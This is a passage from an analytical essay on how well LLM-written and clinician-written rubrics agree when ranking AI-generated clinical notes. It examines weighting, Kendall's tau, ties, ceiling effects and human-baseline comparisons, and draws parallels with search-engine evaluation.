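Here *c*² is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean, and α is coefficient alpha, a standard measure of a set of items' internal consistency. Alpha rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. The weights 6, 3 and 1 have a *c*² of 0.38. For 20 items with an average correlation of 0.2 and a *c*² of 0.5, Rozeboom's formula gives a squared correlation of 0.92, so the weights hardly matter. With five items instead of 20, it gives 0.82. The rubrics in the Hyperscribe study typically had about five criteria, which is rather few for a result that depends on having many items.

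Having many criteria does not guarantee that different weights will produce similar scores either. Rozeboom's approximation assumes that the items share one general theme and have no strong second one. Clinical criteria could easily have a second theme, with accuracy and safety on one side and concision and layout on the other. If the second theme accounts for half as much variance as the first, and *c*² is again 0.5, the squared correlation with the equally weighted score can fall to 0.80 however many criteria there are. Two rubric authors who lean toward opposite themes by that amount would produce scores that correlate at only 0.6.

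The more modest claim that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort" still stands, and it seems right for rubrics. If two rubric authors give medication accuracy weights of 5 and 6, they don't need to discuss the difference, but a difference between 6 and 1 would be worth discussing.

The other condition is that the dimensions correlate positively, which depends on the notes being scored. If some systems are good and others are poor, the poor ones will probably do worse on most criteria, and the dimensions will correlate. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a small study, scored Korean essays on 16 criteria. The essays of all four LLMs outscored the students' essays, and still did after the researchers reweighted the criteria, changed how they mapped ratings to scores and dropped individual essays, but the order among the LLMs varied. Changing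 the weights does not reverse large differences in quality, but it may reverse the differences between similar systems that developers usually need to measure.

### When dimensions trade off

The most direct reply to Wainer is McClelland's (1978) *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions: There are No Free Lunches*. McClelland accepts the mathematics but argues that it addresses the wrong question for anyone choosing among options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. People can reject dominated options without a formula. Among the options that remain, any option that is better than another on one dimension is worse on some other dimension, which pushes the correlations between dimensions below zero.

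When two dimensions correlate at −0.93 and their true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variance in the true scores. McClelland measures how much of the attainable value remains when the wrong weights are used to choose the single best option. In the same example, the option chosen with equal weights has 90% of the attainable value. Reversing the weights, as rubric B does to rubric A, loses 40%. Putting the weights in the right order of importance is usually enough to avoid serious losses, even if their sizes are wrong.

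Dawes and McClelland both discuss the choice of a handgun bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s. The policymakers could not agree how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury, so the researchers advising them weighted the dimensions equally. The bullet they found stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, so it would have ranked higher under any positive weights, just as note 1 ranks above note 2. Dawes nevertheless presents the choice as a success for equal weights. McClelland compares the best bullets with each other. Only three of the 80 could rank first under some set of weights, and the weights alone determined which one did. For someone who put 70% of the weight on stopping power, the equal-weights choice had only 65% of the value of the best bullet.

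Clinical notes have trade-offs of this kind. Completeness and brevity conflict almost by definition, and a note with a length limit resembles the fixed school budget in another of McClelland's examples, where more money for science meant less for something else. The correlations between the four program areas in that example averaged −0.33, the lowest average possible for four areas. In the table above, an average of only −0.2 lowered the correlation between the two rubrics to 0.12.

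Rubric authors' priorities probably affect the ranking more as note-writing systems improve. An early version of a system produces some notes that are bad in every respect, and any two rubrics will score those low. As developers fix the obvious failures, more of the remaining differences will be trade-offs, such as between a longer note that includes everything and a shorter one that a doctor will read.

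Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, argue that rubric criteria should have different weights. In one of their examples, a question about the capital of France, an equally weighted rubric scores a wrong answer above a right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, three overlapping criteria credit a response three times for a single recommendation. They compute weights from an LLM's pairwise comparisons of the criteria. Across six benchmarks of paired responses, these weights picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did. Both methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts on them, so the gain could only come from pairs whose order depends on the weights.

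Overlapping criteria can also make written weights misleading. If a clinician's rubric has one medication criterion with a weight of 6, and an LLM's rubric has three near-identical ones with a weight of 2 each, a wrong dose counts equally in both. If the LLM's three criteria have a weight of 6 each, its rubric gives medications three times the clinician's weight, even though each criterion has the same written weight as the clinician's.

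### Rare errors, missing criteria and new systems

Tau counts every pair of notes equally, so a grave error in one note may barely affect it. Suppose two rubrics rank 99 notes identically, but a hundredth note contains a dangerous dose, and rubric A ranks it last while rubric B ranks it first. The rubrics disagree on all 99 pairs that include that note, but there are 4,950 pairs in total, so tau is still 0.96. In general, disagreement over the rank of one note among *n* can lower tau by at most 4/*n*. With ten notes per case the limit is 0.4, which is easy to notice in a single case. But if a study reports the median tau over several hundred cases, a few cases with such a note will hardly change it.

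Omitting a dimension from a rubric is the extreme case of different weights, because it gives that dimension a weight of zero. The omission affects the ranking only when notes differ on that dimension in a way that the other criteria don't already reflect. People reading the rubric may also miss the omission, because they naturally assess the criteria that are there. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria from sound rubrics, the average rating for how essential each criterion was stayed about the same, because the remaining criteria were as good as before.

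Agreement between two rubrics can change when they are applied to a new system, even if the rubrics stay the same. Suppose a developer tests two rubrics on notes from an older LLM, whose weak notes have wrong doses, missing problems and rambling sentences all at once. The dimensions correlate at 0.8, and the rubrics with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 4) agree at 0.96. A newer LLM writes fluent, complete notes and makes its occasional medication errors in notes that are otherwise excellent. The dimensions are now almost uncorrelated, and the same two rubrics agree at about 0.55. The earlier result doesn't apply to the newer LLM, but the developer would find this out only by computing the agreement again. Something similar may have happened in the Hyperscribe data, where agreement between the clinicians' rubrics changed from version to version although the rubrics did not.

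A developer can create a note like note 5 by editing a good note to include a wrong dose, without waiting for a new system to produce one.

### Shared defects and score levels

All the failures so far show up in tau if the right notes are in the set. Two others never do.

Suppose that every note in a set omits the patient's penicillin allergy, perhaps because the software never passes the allergy list to the LLM, and that rubric A gains an allergy criterion with a weight of 10 while rubric B stays the same. Notes 1 to 4 all fail the new criterion, so their scores on A fall from 100, 85, 59 and 32 to 50, 42.5, 29.5 and 16. Halving every score does not change the order, so tau between A and B is still 1. Yet note 1 has a perfect score on B and loses half its marks on A for an omission that could kill someone. No ranking statistic can detect a defect that all the notes share, however many notes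 there are. Such defects are a realistic worry when one piece of software produces all the notes, because a fault early in the process affects every one of them.

Tau also stays the same under any change to one set of scores that preserves their order, such as adding 10 points to every score or stretching the top of the scale. Two rubrics can therefore rank notes identically and still pass different numbers of them, as in the earlier example with a release mark of 80.

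The problem goes further when researchers compute tau separately for each case, as Shah and colleagues did, because the change can then differ from case to case. Here are two notes for a complicated patient and two for a simple one:

| Note | Clinician's rubric | LLM's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated patient, note 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Complicated patient, note 2 | 50 | 80 |
| Simple patient, note 1 | 85 | 85 |
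| Simple patient, note 2 | 75 | 75 |

The two rubrics rank the notes within each case identically, so tau is 1 for both cases. Across all four notes, three pairs are concordant and three are discordant, so tau is 0. A hospital with time to review only the two lowest-scoring notes would check both of the complicated patient's notes if it used the clinician's rubric. If it used the LLM's rubric, it would check one note from each patient, and the note that the clinician's rubric scores lowest would come second. With time for only one note, it would miss that one and check the other patient's instead.

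### Agreement on a particular set of notes

Ranking agreement therefore depends on the outputs scored as well as the two rubrics. An LLM's rubric and a clinician's may have a tau of 0.9 on one set of notes but agree less on another. A reported tau is more useful with a description of the notes and how they varied, including how strongly the dimensions correlated and whether any note contained a serious error in otherwise good text.

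There is a strong argument that differences in weights don't matter for some purposes. Suppose a developer generates ten notes for a case and wants to keep the best one. If both rubrics rank the notes identically, the developer will keep the same note whichever rubric is used, and doesn't need to know whose weights are right or get two experts to agree on them. Dawes gave a similar answer to critics who complained that correlations ignore the consequences of errors. A graduate school with a fixed number of places has to pick the best of its applicants, and nothing is better for that than a good ranking. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables Does Not Matter* (1998) draws the same conclusion from Wilks's theorem for any decision that works down a list from the top, because under the usual conditions the order stays almost constant whatever the weights.

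The argument is sound when only the order of these particular outputs matters. It applies to choosing among drafts, and it can apply to choosing between two versions of a system if the rubrics rank the versions alike. It doesn't apply to deciding whether to release a note to a patient's chart, because the best of ten drafts may still have the wrong dose. The argument also requires both rankings. Once a developer drops the clinician's rubric to save money, the next batch of notes will have only the LLM rubric's ranking, and the earlier agreement will carry over only if the new notes vary in the same way as the old ones.

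## What it means to match the agreement between two clinicians

A tau of 0.42 is hard to interpret alone, since two rubrics may disagree because one of them is poor or because the notes are hard to rank. Shah and colleagues therefore compare the agreement between a clinician and an LLM with the agreement between two clinicians on the same notes. For the last three versions of Hyperscribe, the two were about equal. Evaluations of LLM judges often use the same comparison. But equal agreement doesn't show that an LLM is as good as a clinician, because the LLM usually doesn't differ from clinicians in the same way that they differ from one another.

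### The noise argument

Suppose a clinician's score for a note has two parts. One is a judgment that clinicians share, T. The other is the clinician's own, E, and comes from fatigue, habit or a detail that nobody else noticed. All three have a standard deviation of 1, and each clinician's E is unrelated to T and to every other clinician's E. If two clinicians' scores correlate at *r*, then

clinician's score = √*r* × T + √(1 − *r*) × E,

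since T is all that the two scores have in common, and √*r* × √*r* = *r*. Now take an LLM that gives the same score every time. Its scores correlate with T at *p* and are unrelated to any clinician's E. Its correlation with each clinician is

*p* × √*r*.

The LLM's correlation with each clinician equals the correlation between the two clinicians, *r*, when its correlation with their common judgment *T* is *p* = √*r*. If the clinicians correlate at 0.43, the LLM matches them with a *p* of 0.66, which means that it shares only 43% of the variance in *T*. An LLM that reproduced *T* perfectly would still correlate with each clinician at only 0.66 because of that clinician's noise. The correlation between the two clinicians is lower because it includes noise from both.

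A single clinician's scores correlate with T at √*r*, or 0.66, so T explains 43% of their variance, the same share as for an LLM that matches the baseline. On any one note, such an LLM therefore predicts the shared judgment as well as one clinician does. Averaging the scores of five clinicians raises the correlation with T to 0.89, because the other 57% of the variance differs from person to person and partly cancels. The LLM's other 57% is the same on every run, so averaging five runs leaves its correlation at 0.66.

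When a developer averages scores over hundreds of cases, much of the clinicians' noise will cancel. But if the LLM consistently favors long notes, and version 5 of a system writes longer notes than version 4, that bias will remain in the average however many cases there are. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish human errors, which are often random and show up as low agreement, from machine errors, which tend to be systematic and which agreement statistics were not designed to detect.

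### When the comparison averages one side

Many comparisons further favor the LLM by comparing it with an average of human ratings. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares an LLM judge with the mean of 16 experts, but compares the experts with one another in pairs, and concludes that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. If pairs of experts correlated at 0.3, any one expert would correlate at about 0.51 with the mean of 16 others, so an ordinary expert would easily pass the same test. Combining the ratings of several LLMs has a similar effect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using the humans' majority vote raised LLM–human agreement by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, and using the LLMs' majority vote raised it by 0.07.

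*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known medical example, a benchmark of 35 tests of LLMs on medical tasks. A jury of three LLMs rated the accuracy, completeness and clarity of free-text outputs, and 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same outputs, with at least two rating each one. The table shows how well the jury and two automatic measures of similarity to a reference text agreed with the clinicians.

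| Outputs | LLM jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.426 |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.458 |
| 25 answers to medical questions | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.520 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinician raters. BERTScore would also qualify by the same test, because it too exceeds the clinicians' figure on the full set, even though it only measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On the clinical notes, the jury fell well below both the clinicians and ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words. With only 56 outputs in the full set, the jury's 95% interval runs from 0.100 to 0.690, which is too wide to place it above or below the clinicians.

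The comparison also has the averaging problem, because it compares the jury's mean with the clinicians' mean, while the baseline compares single clinicians with each other. The figures are intraclass correlations for the average of two ratings, which equal 2*c* / (1 + *c*) for an ordinary correlation *c*. Converting them back gives a correlation of about 0.31 between the jury and the clinicians' mean, and about 0.27 between single clinicians. Under the noise model, a single clinician would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of two others, so the jury's small lead becomes a small deficit when both are compared with a mean of clinicians. With so few outputs, neither the lead nor the deficit is distinguishable from zero.

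*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The benchmark has 718 conversations in which a user in distress turns to a chatbot, each with a clinician-edited rubric. Three clinicians and a panel of three LLMs judged whether responses met the criteria in 75 of the conversations, making 2,908 judgments in total. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.732 between the panel's majority vote and each clinician, compared with 0.640 between pairs of clinicians. Rein and colleagues had picked the best of 455 possible panels, but kappa was still 0.726 when they chose the panel using some conversations and tested it on others. They don't conclude that the panel has more expertise than the clinicians, because a majority vote of three judges averages out noise that a single rater's labels contain.

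Kappa behaves roughly like a correlation for yes-or-no labels. Under the noise model, if two clinicians' labels correlate at 0.64, the mean of three clinicians' labels would correlate with a fourth's at about 0.73, the same as the LLM panel. The panel therefore did about as well as three clinicians together might, and its score is not far below the 0.80 that a perfect judge would reach. This is good evidence for using the panel to apply these criteria, but not for letting LLMs decide the criteria, since clinicians had already reworded 88.5% of the ones LLMs drafted.

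### A fairer baseline

A direct remedy is to give a human the same task as the LLM. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared the LLM with the median of all the human raters, then held out each human in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. The paper reanalyzed three software-engineering benchmarks. In one, six people rated commit messages, the short descriptions programmers attach to code changes. On the messages where raters differed most, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating. The humans had an alpha of 0.40 with one another, but a held-out human had an alpha of 0.57 with the median of the others. Most of GPT-4's apparent lead therefore came from being compared with a median, which is less noisy than individual ratings. Over all items, the held-out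 humans did better than the LLM in all nine comparisons across the three benchmarks, although the difference for code readability was not statistically significant.

Elangovan and colleagues had earlier found that when an LLM agrees with humans more than they agree with one another, its lead depends on the difficult items. In a test of whether one sentence implies another, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the human majority was 0.72, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.70. On sentence pairs where every human gave the same answer, the LLM's agreement was only 0.83. Where the humans agreed least, its agreement with the majority was 0.37, and theirs with one another was 0.04. Even a simulated rater that labels at random can score fairly well on these difficult items, because when two people disagree about a yes-or-no answer, any third answer will match one of them.

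However, splitting items this way exaggerates the contrast. Humans score 1 on unanimous items by definition, and sorting items by disagreement guarantees that they score low on the rest. He et al. checked this by putting a human in the LLM's place and classifying code summaries as contested based on the remaining raters' disagreement. On those summaries, the human scored 0.39 to 0.48 higher than the remaining raters. A lead on contested items is therefore poor evidence of better judgment, whether the lead is an LLM's or a human's.

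Shah and colleagues avoid the averaging problem because they compare o3's rubric with each clinician's rubric separately. The rest of the noise argument still applies, with each clinician's personal choice of criteria and weights in place of E. A rubric that covers what most clinicians would mention and has no quirks of its own could match any one clinician well while omitting the same important thing in every case.

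### What physicians disagree about

The argument so far treats everything that clinicians don't share as noise. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines whether that is reasonable, using 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion and usually graded by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

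Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the met-or-not-met labels into three parts. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, the physician for 2.4%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. The 2.4% means few physicians are generally strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer could not raise the baseline much by dropping or recalibrating harsh graders.

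The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses, such as one mentioning an emergency referral and another leaving it out, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. The published figures allow a rough separation of the two. When two physicians disagree, their labels (0 and 1) have a variance of 0.5, and multiplying this by the 22.5% disagreement rate gives about 0.11. The total variance of the labels is 0.18, so about 60% of it is disagreement over the same response and criterion, and about 40% is differences that physicians agree on. *r* is therefore around 0.4, and a perfect grader would correlate with an individual physician at only about 0.63.

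No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement is random. Some of it could come from one physician correctly noticing a problem that the other missed. The shared judgment T would then be the wrong target for that response, and an LLM that followed it perfectly would miss the problem too. Agreement statistics can't distinguish a physician who noticed a real problem from one who graded carelessly. That requires asking the physicians for their reasons or grading the response against what later happened to the patient.

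Part of the disagreement comes from the test materials. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they show that a developer can lower the baseline of clinician agreement by writing vaguer cases. Rein and colleagues found a similar problem in their own guidelines, which did not specify whether a chatbot's reply had to name a user's distress or could just act on it. Their clinicians agreed least on whether the chatbot had recognized that distress.

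The baseline also depends on which clinicians supply it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 items, with a kappa of 0.88, but that clinician and a second one had a kappa of only 0.47 on the same items. An LLM with a kappa of 0.6 would be better than a clinician by the 0.47 baseline and much worse by the 0.88 baseline. Shah and colleagues had many more clinicians, but only two for each case.

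Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the MedHELM result as a sign that the LLM jury was more consistent than the clinicians, not necessarily that it had better judgment. That fits the noise argument, but the interval on the jury's score is wide, so even the claim about consistency is tentative.

### How the mix of notes affects tau

A matched baseline tells us how a typical clinician would do on a set of notes, but a respectable tau for both clinicians and LLMs can come from very coarse agreement. Suppose two rubrics agree only on which *m* of ten notes are the better ones, and otherwise order the notes at random. They agree on all *m* × (10 − *m*) pairs that cross the line, and the other pairs cancel on average, so

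expected tau = *m* × (10 − *m*) / 45.

| Notes in the smaller group | Expected tau |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.56 |

The last row repeats the earlier calculation, 25/45, for five notes from each of two providers. It is an illustration, not a finding about Hyperscribe, since nobody has reported how often the rubrics agreed on which provider's notes were better. Coarse agreement could also come from a few failed notes. In versions 5 to 7, three quarters of scores were about 80 or higher, but the standard deviation was about 28 points, so some notes must have scored very low. If two of the ten notes for a case are nearly empty, any two sensible rubrics will rank them last, which alone gives an expected tau of 0.36.

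Reporting agreement within each provider would help to separate these possibilities. With five notes from each, 25 pairs cross between providers and 20 do not, so

overall tau = (25 × tau across providers + 20 × tau within providers) / 45.

An overall tau of 0.42 could mean 0.42 both for pairs across providers and for pairs within them. It could also mean 0.60 across providers and 0.20 within them, and a developer who has already chosen a provider would care mostly about the 0.20.

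### Ties and ceiling compression

Tied scores complicate this comparison, and they become more common as outputs improve. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines ties in machine translation, where researchers use tau to check automatic scores against human ones. In its English–German data, 53% of translation pairs had tied human scores, mostly because both translations were error-free.

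Suppose two rubrics score five notes like this:

| Note | Clinician's rubric | LLM's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 90 |
| D | 80 | 100 |
| E | 60 | 60 |

Of the ten pairs, four are concordant and one (C and D) is discordant. Two pairs tie only under the clinician's rubric, two tie only under the LLM's, and one ties under both. The simplest version of tau, tau-a, divides by all ten pairs and gives (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.30. The common alternative is

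tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂)),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers tied under only the first or only the second rubric. Here it gives 3 / √(7 × 7) = 0.43. Ignoring all tied pairs gives 3 / 5 = 0.60. The choice of formula thus moves the result by more than any gap between clinicians and o3 in the Hyperscribe study, which doesn't specify its formula. Deutsch and colleagues prefer the plain share of pairs that both raters order alike or both tie, which is 50% in this example.

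When one rubric gives all ten notes the same score, tau-b is undefined, and researchers usually leave the case out of the average. This can make the average misleading. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one automatic metric's scores into a few broad bands, and its average tau-b rose sharply, largely because all the translations in some difficult sets then had the same score and those sets were left out. In the Hyperscribe data, cases in which every note scores 100 may be left out in the same way, and the cases left out when comparing two clinicians may differ from those left out when comparing a clinician with o3.

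Ceiling compression lowers agreement even when no scores are exactly tied. The correlation between two clinicians' scores is the variance they share divided by the total variance of each clinician's scores. If real differences between notes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each clinician's individual variation also has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50. If better LLMs halve the real differences and the individual variation stays the same, the correlation falls to 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports an extreme case for LLM-scored benchmarks, in which differences between ten frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of test items.

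For Hyperscribe, Shah and colleagues report that the margins separating notes shrank from 17–24 points to 8–9. They reasonably attribute the fall in clinician–clinician agreement to these smaller margins rather than to less consistent clinicians. But this makes o3's comparison with the clinicians less reassuring, because compressed scores lower the level of agreement it has to match. Shah and colleagues suggest that LLM rubrics are most reliable as proxy experts when scores are compressed, but a given tau also matches the clinicians' most easily under those conditions.

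### Did the LLM's rubrics improve?

Shah and colleagues argue that compression cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, clinician–LLM agreement should have fallen along with clinician–clinician agreement, but it held steady or rose. They conclude that the LLM's rubrics also got better at ranking notes as clinicians would.

The rubrics themselves probably did not improve, since apparently the same 823 were used for all seven versions and only the notes changed. A fixed rubric may still suit one set of notes better than another, but then the improvement comes from how well the rubric fits those notes, and it could disappear with the next version.

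Clinician–LLM tau also rose only modestly. It was already 0.44 at version 3, before the newer LLMs arrived, and was 0.42 at version 7. Most of the change in the gap came from a larger fall in clinician–clinician tau, from an average of about 0.53 over the first four versions to 0.41 over the last three. Even so, something besides noise in the clinicians' rubrics may have changed. Converting the medians to correlations and applying the noise formula suggests that o3's rubrics shared about 43% of the variance of the clinicians' common judgment at version 1 and 61% at version 7. These figures are rough because the conversion assumes normally distributed scores, and many scores were tied at 100.

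Several explanations fit these numbers without any better rubrics. All of them are inferences, and nobody has tested them.

The clinicians wrote their criteria after looking at Hyperscribe notes, and a rubric was accepted only if it separated the best note from the worst. If those notes came mostly from earlier configurations, two clinicians working on the same case would often have seen the same failure and written criteria for it. Their rubrics would agree well as long as Hyperscribe kept making that mistake. Once newer LLMs stopped making it, every note would meet those criteria, so the criteria would no longer separate the notes and agreement would fall. o3 received the patient's existing note but none of the Hyperscribe notes that the clinicians compared, so its rubrics never had this advantage. This seems the most plausible reason for the decline in agreement between clinicians, though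 it does not explain a rise in clinician–LLM agreement.

A rise in agreement could come from the two criteria that every rubric had to include, whether o3 or a clinician wrote it, on completeness and on not repeating the chart. With the specific errors gone, more of the remaining differences between notes may have fallen under these two criteria. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models might also have differed more from each other than the older ones did, which would make it easier for any two rubrics to rank their notes the same way.

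Ties could also have contributed. Scores varied slightly more between runs under o3's rubrics than under the clinicians', which weakly suggests that fewer notes scored exactly 100 under o3's rubrics. In tau-a, a pair that ties under either rubric counts in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. If the clinicians' rubrics each produced many ties and o3's produced fewer, the maximum tau would be lower between two clinicians' rubrics than between a clinician's rubric and o3's, even if all three reflected the same judgment.

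It would help to decide between these explanations if the clinicians wrote new rubrics after reading version 7 notes, without seeing their old rubrics. If agreement between the clinicians recovered, their original rubrics had probably gone out of date. Recomputing tau without the two required criteria would take less work, since it needs only the existing criterion-level scores.

### One scorer for both rubrics

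The Hyperscribe study also used the same LLM scorer for both kinds of rubric, which can itself produce agreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, points out that they often conflate separate aspects of quality, such as fluency and relevance. A scorer that does this would rank notes similarly even under quite different rubrics.

To see the effect on the baseline, suppose each rubric's score is the sum of a part that depends on the rubric's author, with a variance of 1, and a part that the scorer adds under any rubric, with a variance of *h*. If the authors' parts correlate at *c*, the scores correlate at

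(*h* + *c*) / (*h* + 1).

If *c* is 0.5 for two clinicians and 0.2 for a clinician and an LLM, the correlations with no scorer effect are 0.50 and 0.20. They rise to 0.75 and 0.60 when *h* = 1, and to 0.90 and 0.84 when *h* = 4. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, even though the authors disagree as much as before. In this simple model, a shared scorer can make the two kinds of pair look nearly equal when the underlying agreement between their authors is very different, although it cannot put the LLM ahead of the clinicians.

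Using a different LLM for each rubric would remove only part of the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to three LLM judges and to two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. On all seven sets of outputs with graded scales, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one set of chatbot replies, weighted kappa averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and humans. Where one of the classifier-like models was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. Some of this may come from rating conventions that the human raters followed but the written criteria left out.

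Correlated errors also make a panel of judges less informative than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine LLM judges amount to two effective votes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed.

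Human scorers have similar faults. In the essay-scoring audit, Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the tendency to let an overall impression influence every separate score. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more of it than trained humans, though the audit leaves the question unresolved. The problem in the Hyperscribe study is that a single scorer applied every rubric, which would also be a problem if the scorer were human. If several clinicians scored a sample of the notes under both kinds of rubric, the results would show how much of the agreement depends on the LLM scorer.

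### What to report alongside tau

Shah and colleagues recommend publishing the variance and interquartile range of scores, and the margins between notes, alongside any agreement figure so that readers can recognize ceiling compression. These statistics should describe the spread within each case, because tau compares only notes for the same case. A wide spread across all 823 cases could hide sets of ten nearly identical notes. The version of tau, the share of tied pairs and the number of cases left out because tau was undefined also matter.

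*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of where raters disagree. For Hyperscribe, the most useful interval would be for the difference between clinician–clinician and clinician–LLM tau, because the claim is based on that difference. It should be calculated by resampling patients instead of cases, since many cases share a patient. A study with notes from two providers should also report a separate tau for each provider.

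A held-out baseline needs more clinicians per case. According to He and colleagues, averaging out noise effectively takes at least four raters, so each Hyperscribe case would need two more rubrics. At $29.50 per rubric, adding them to 100 cases would cost $5,900. Some may already exist, because 3,060 clinician rubrics passed the acceptance test and the comparison used 1,646. It is unclear how many of the others came from a third or fourth clinician.

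## What search evaluation and examinations learned from the same test

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied ranking agreement since the 1960s. They run each system on the same set of queries over a fixed collection of documents, and the system returns a ranked list for each query. Human assessors mark which documents are relevant, and a system scores well if relevant documents appear near the top of its lists. These marks serve the same purpose as a rubric for clinical notes and raise the same concern, because another assessor might mark different documents, which could change which system scores best.

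### Assessors who disagree and rankings that barely move

Voorhees (1998) tested this at NIST, the US standards agency, which runs an annual evaluation called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). According to NIST, the experiment used three independent sets of relevance judgments for each of 48 queries. Any two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Voorhees then ranked the competing systems under many combinations of the judgments. NIST gives the average tau between the resulting rankings as 0.938, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees concluded that comparisons between systems are stable even when assessors differ substantially.

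Researchers now often treat two sets of judgments as interchangeable for ranking systems if their tau is at least 0.9, which means they put 95% of pairs in the same order. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests 0.9 as a minimum for replacing human labels with an LLM's. The threshold seems to be based on how closely human assessors' rankings happen to agree, not on the consequences of picking the wrong system, so there is little reason to apply it to clinical notes.

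The finding has held up in newer conditions. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight retrieval researchers rejudge 43 queries from 2019, with two researchers per query. On a four-grade scale, the overlap with the original grades was only 0.15, yet the rankings of systems had a tau of about 0.90. (Their summary of Voorhees's work gives an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.89, perhaps from a second TREC collection.) Much of the disagreement came from what the annotators thought the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling wanting to know what to expect. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and needed only the link between the two conditions, and so marked almost everything as irrelevant.

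Some kinds of disagreement do change rankings. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) reports that when relevance labels were assigned at random, the best systems looked like the worst. The best systems succeed partly by finding documents that the others miss, and they get little credit for this when labels are random. Voorhees's assessors must therefore have agreed about something that separates good systems from bad ones, even though they disagreed about half the documents.

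### Averaging over queries

Search researchers average each system's scores over all the queries before they rank the systems, and this averaging accounts for much of the agreement between LLM and human rankings. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade documents from 0 to 3, to score 77 sets of search results that 19 teams had submitted to TREC. NIST's assessors judged 27 of the queries without help from the LLM. For those 27 queries, the table gives the tau between LLM and human rankings when scores are averaged before ranking, and the average tau when systems are ranked on each query separately.

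| What the score measures | Tau after averaging 27 queries | Average tau within one query |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the top 20 results | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Quality of the top 100 results | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Share of relevant documents in the top 100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A simple model explains the gap. Suppose that each system is equally good on every query, and that the two judges' disagreements on one query are unrelated to their disagreements on the next. Averaging over *n* queries then leaves the differences in quality intact and divides the variance of the disagreements by *n*. If the two judges' scores correlate at *r* on one query, their averages correlate at

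*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A tau of 0.553 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.76. For 27 queries, the formula gives an *r* of 0.99, or a tau of 0.90, close to the 0.89 that Upadhyay and colleagues found. For nine queries, it gives a tau of about 0.84, but random thirds of their queries averaged 0.77, so the formula overestimates agreement for small sets.

The Hyperscribe result belongs in the right-hand column because Shah and colleagues computed tau within each case. Their 0.42 is therefore comparable with 0.553, not with 0.890 or the 0.9 convention. In this respect, the comparison with search favors LLM-written rubrics. If the same ten systems had written the notes in every case, and disagreements canceled as the formula assumes, averaging over 27 cases would raise a tau of 0.42 to about 0.86. A developer choosing between systems could reasonably hope for a similar increase, although nobody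 has measured it for clinician and LLM rubrics. The averaging doesn't help a doctor decide whether to sign a single patient's note.

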